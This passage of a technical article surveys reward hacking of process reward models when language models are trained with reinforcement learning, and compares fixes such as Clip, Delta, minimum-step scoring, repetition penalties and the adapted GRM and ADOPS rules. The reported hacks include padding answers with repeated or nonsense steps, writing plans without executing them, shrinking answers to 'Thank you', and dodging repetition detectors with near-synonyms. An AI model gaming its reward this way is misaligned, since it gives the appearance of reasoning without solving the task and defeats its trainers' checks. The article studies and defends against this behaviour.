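where η (eta) is a threshold. A step that scores at least η earns nothing, and a weaker step loses the shortfall. *Delta* replaces the scores with differences:

sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for each step before the last two

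sₖ for the second-last step

0 for the last step

The last step earns no process reward because the reward for the final answer already covers it. A designer can also apply Clip first and then take the differences between the clipped scores. The table shows the calculation for a five-step answer with η = 0.8.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
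| Clip | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Delta | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The Delta total is simply the score of the first step, because the later scores cancel as the potentials do in conservative shaping.

Suppose the model pads this answer with either ten more copies of step 3 or ten nonsense steps at the end that score 0.12 each.

| Rule | Original | Ten copies of step 3 | Ten nonsense steps |
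|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.1 | 13.1 | 5.3 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Clip | −0.2 | −0.2 | −7.0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Neither kind of padding increases the total reward under Clip or Delta. Adding nonsense steps leaves the total unchanged under Delta, but the model still gets some guidance because many learning algorithms credit a step with all the rewards from that point on. Under Delta, that credit equals the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer, so a nonsense step gets 0.12 and a good one gets 0.9.

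Averaging the step scores limits the total reward, but copying an above-average step still raises the average. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes another way to exploit an average. The share of correct steps made up 40% of the reward, and models learned to raise it by splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps. Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a solution to test two rules, averaging and a penalty for each step. With enough repeats, both rules scored the padded version above the original.

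### The term that Delta leaves over

Delta is nearly the same as undiscounted conservative shaping that uses the negative of the score as its potential. But after the other terms cancel, conservative shaping leaves a term that depends only on the starting state, which here is the question and which the model cannot change. Delta instead leaves the score of the first step, which the model writes itself.

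The model can therefore gain by choosing an opening that scores well instead of one that leads to the right answer more often. Suppose one opening scores 0.98 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time, while another scores 0.6 and leads to one 80% of the time. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, the first opening earns 1.68 on average and the second 1.40. With the 5 points that Gao and colleagues used, the second earns more, 4.60 against 4.48.

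Combining the two rules removes much of this problem, because the leftover term becomes the clipped score of the first step, which is zero if that step reaches the threshold.

### What the two rules gained in training

Gao and colleagues compared these rewards on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The first column gives results for a model that always picks the most probable next token, and the second for one that samples each token according to its probability.

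| Training reward | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer + summed scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The figures given for summed scores are those after the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse, and accuracy was 29.66% after the second pass and 12.36% after the fifth.

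There is strong evidence that Clip and Delta prevent the collapse, but weaker evidence that process scores are worth adding at all. Across six models, the combined rule changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. With random sampling, it raised every model's accuracy, by 0.41 to 1.84 points.

### Scoring an answer by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to summing step rewards. Their method, PURE, values an answer by its lowest-scoring step. The return equals that step's score up to and including that step, and is zero afterwards. In the five-step example, the value is 0.6, and adding copies of step 3 doesn't change it.

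In practice the program multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results as usual:

weight of step k = exp(−sₖ/T) / Σ exp(−sⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all the steps in the answer. The smaller the temperature T, the more of the weight falls on the worst step. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which gives the example a total of 0.66 instead of 0.6. Ten copies of step 3 raise this to 0.72, and a hundred raise it to 0.85. Padding can therefore still dilute a bad step, but the total can never exceed the highest single score.

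They tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics tests before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%. The model had learned to write plans without carrying them out, because planning steps scored higher than calculations. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone.

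Combining process scores with a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain over either reward alone came from AMC23, which has only 40 questions. On the other four tests, the mixture averaged 46.0%, compared with about 45.3% for either reward alone.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the temperature on Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size. The average score was 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1. However, all five test scores at T = 0.1 are identical to the paper's scores for a different training reward, so one of the two sets may be an error.

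Scoring an answer by its lowest step score discourages padding but favours very short answers, because another step can lower the minimum but never raise it. When Cheng and colleagues used process scores alone, the model was exploiting them by training step 270, and its answers shrank to "Thank you" or nothing. The scorer's input ends at the current step, so the score cannot reflect that no solution will follow. Process scores are generally risky as the only reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained models that earned more than 0.9 from a scorer while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

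Repetition also returned in a run that combined doubled process scores with checks of some final answers. The model began producing long, highly repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then tried giving such answers no reward for correctness. This helped little because their detector searched for matching stretches of text, and the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms.

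### Penalising the repetition itself

Other designers leave the scores unchanged and subtract a penalty when the model repeats itself. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* applies the loop penalty of 0.3 described earlier to a single competition problem. A judge model checks the solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A correct final answer earns 1 regardless of the milestones.

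The judge marks each milestone only as present or absent, so repeating one should earn nothing even without the penalty. The penalty is a second safeguard against the judge's mistakes. Its effect is limited because the total cannot fall below zero. A model that has reached only the first two milestones can lose only 0.10, while one that has reached all five drops from 0.60 to 0.30.

With this reward the model solved the problem in 92.2% of attempts, compared with 10.2% with a reward for the final answer alone. The paper does not report a run with the milestones but without the loop penalty, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

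*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a model to write critiques of answers and gives it a process reward for matching critiques that people wrote. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its reward for the right verdict fell. The researchers then instructed the scorer that assigns the process reward to check for repeated arguments first.

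Repetition can also occur across answers. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents that describe an image of a puzzle and predict the result of their next move. A judge model compares the descriptions and predictions with the true positions. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes to avoid, agents increasingly used stock sentences such as "The player will be at the position of the gift", whatever the image showed.

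Their penalty, which they used in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, subtracts 0.1 only if two conditions hold:

1. The sentence is among those the agent has produced most often.
2. Its F1 score is below 0.7. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the stated facts are right with how many of the true facts the agent stated.

The second condition protects useful repetition. The player is often below the box, and the agent loses no reward for saying so each time it is true. A plain frequency penalty would push the agent to reword the same fact.

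Whether a penalty of 0.1 is enough depends on how the agent earns its reward. Wang and colleagues give each description a weight of 0.5 and allow either a yes-or-no verdict or a graded score. If the graded score is F1, a stock sentence that scores 0.6 earns 0.30, or 0.20 after the penalty. They do not report a test with and without the penalty.

### Repeated word sequences in long reasoning

A model can also learn to pad its reasoning when the individual steps aren't scored. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) based rewards on whether the final answer was right and how long the reasoning was. They penalised wrong answers more when the reasoning was short, to encourage longer reasoning on difficult problems.

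With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. Repetition is the easiest way to make a wrong answer longer, so the model is rewarded for repeating itself on any question it can't solve.

Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for any sequence of N tokens that had already occurred in the answer. It worked better when they applied it to the repeated tokens than when they applied it once to the whole answer. Discounting the penalty also helped, presumably because less of it then reached the sound reasoning before the repetition.

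A small N flags ordinary phrases such as "the number of", which recur in any careful solution, while a large N lets the model avoid detection by changing a word now and then. Even a well-chosen N would not catch the near-synonyms that defeated Cheng and colleagues' detector.

### Two rules that remove the leftover term

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) adapted GRM and ADOPS, their earlier methods for novelty bonuses, to process scores. Both adaptations assume no discounting and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

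The new GRM subtracts the answer's average score from every step:

reward for step k = sₖ − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

In the five-step example the average is 0.82, so the rewards are 0.08, −0.02, 0.08, −0.22 and 0.08. They add up to zero, as they do for an answer of any length. The new version drops the original rule against subtracting a bonus before the agent receives it, since the average includes the scores of later steps. This causes no difficulty in practice, because the program can calculate the rewards once the answer is complete. Without discounting, the subtracted amounts cannot grow to the sizes that ruined training with PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge.

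The new ADOPS changes a score only where it could affect which answer is best. Let P be the total process score that an answer collects from a given step to its end. Let U* be the total that the best policy for correctness would collect from the same point, or zero if that is negative. The program adds to the step's score

min(0, 1 + U* − P − ε) if the final answer is wrong

max(0, U* − P) if the final answer is correct

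where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose U* is 4 and a padded answer collects 13 but ends wrongly. The correction subtracts slightly more than 8, which leaves just under 5. The correction raises any correct answer to at least 4, and the reward for correctness brings it to at least 5. The wrong answer therefore stays just behind, however much padding it contains.

Forbes and colleagues compared the rules on VersaPRM, a collection of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning is labelled 1 if good and −1 if poor. For each question, they worked out which stored answers would earn the highest total under each rule. Several answers can tie.

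| Rule | Correct, ranked best | Correct, ranked lower | Wrong, ranked best | Wrong, ranked lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Adapted GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| Adapted ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Delta appears to rank wrong answers first more often than the plain sum, but this is partly because it produces many more ties. Of the answers ranked first, about 30% were wrong under the sum and 21% under Delta. The sum's main fault is that it doesn't rank most correct answers first, probably because another answer to the same question has more good lines.

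Delta's errors come from the leftover term. A wrong answer with a good first line totals 1, while a correct answer with a poor first line totals 0. A wrong answer can therefore beat every correct one only if no correct answer has a good first line. Only 0.6% of the answers were correct ones ranked too low, so many of the 13.5% probably belong to questions for which the collection has no correct answer. Forbes and colleagues did not test Delta combined with Clip, the version that did best in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

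The zeros for GRM follow from its formula. If the step rewards always add up to zero, the total is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however the scorer rates the reasoning. The comparison confirms this on stored answers, but Forbes and colleagues did not train a model with either rule.

GRM's rewards cancel, so it can only move credit from one step of an answer to another. An algorithm that gives every step the total for the whole answer would therefore learn nothing from the process scores. An algorithm that credits each step with the rewards from that point on could learn from them, but padding would still affect how it distributes credit. With ten extra copies of step 3 in the example, each copy earns about 0.03 and the penalty for the weak fourth step grows from 0.22 to 0.27. Only a training run can show whether such shifts help or mislead the model. The original GRM had a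 similar guarantee, and it scored lower than the unmodified bonus on Montezuma's Revenge.
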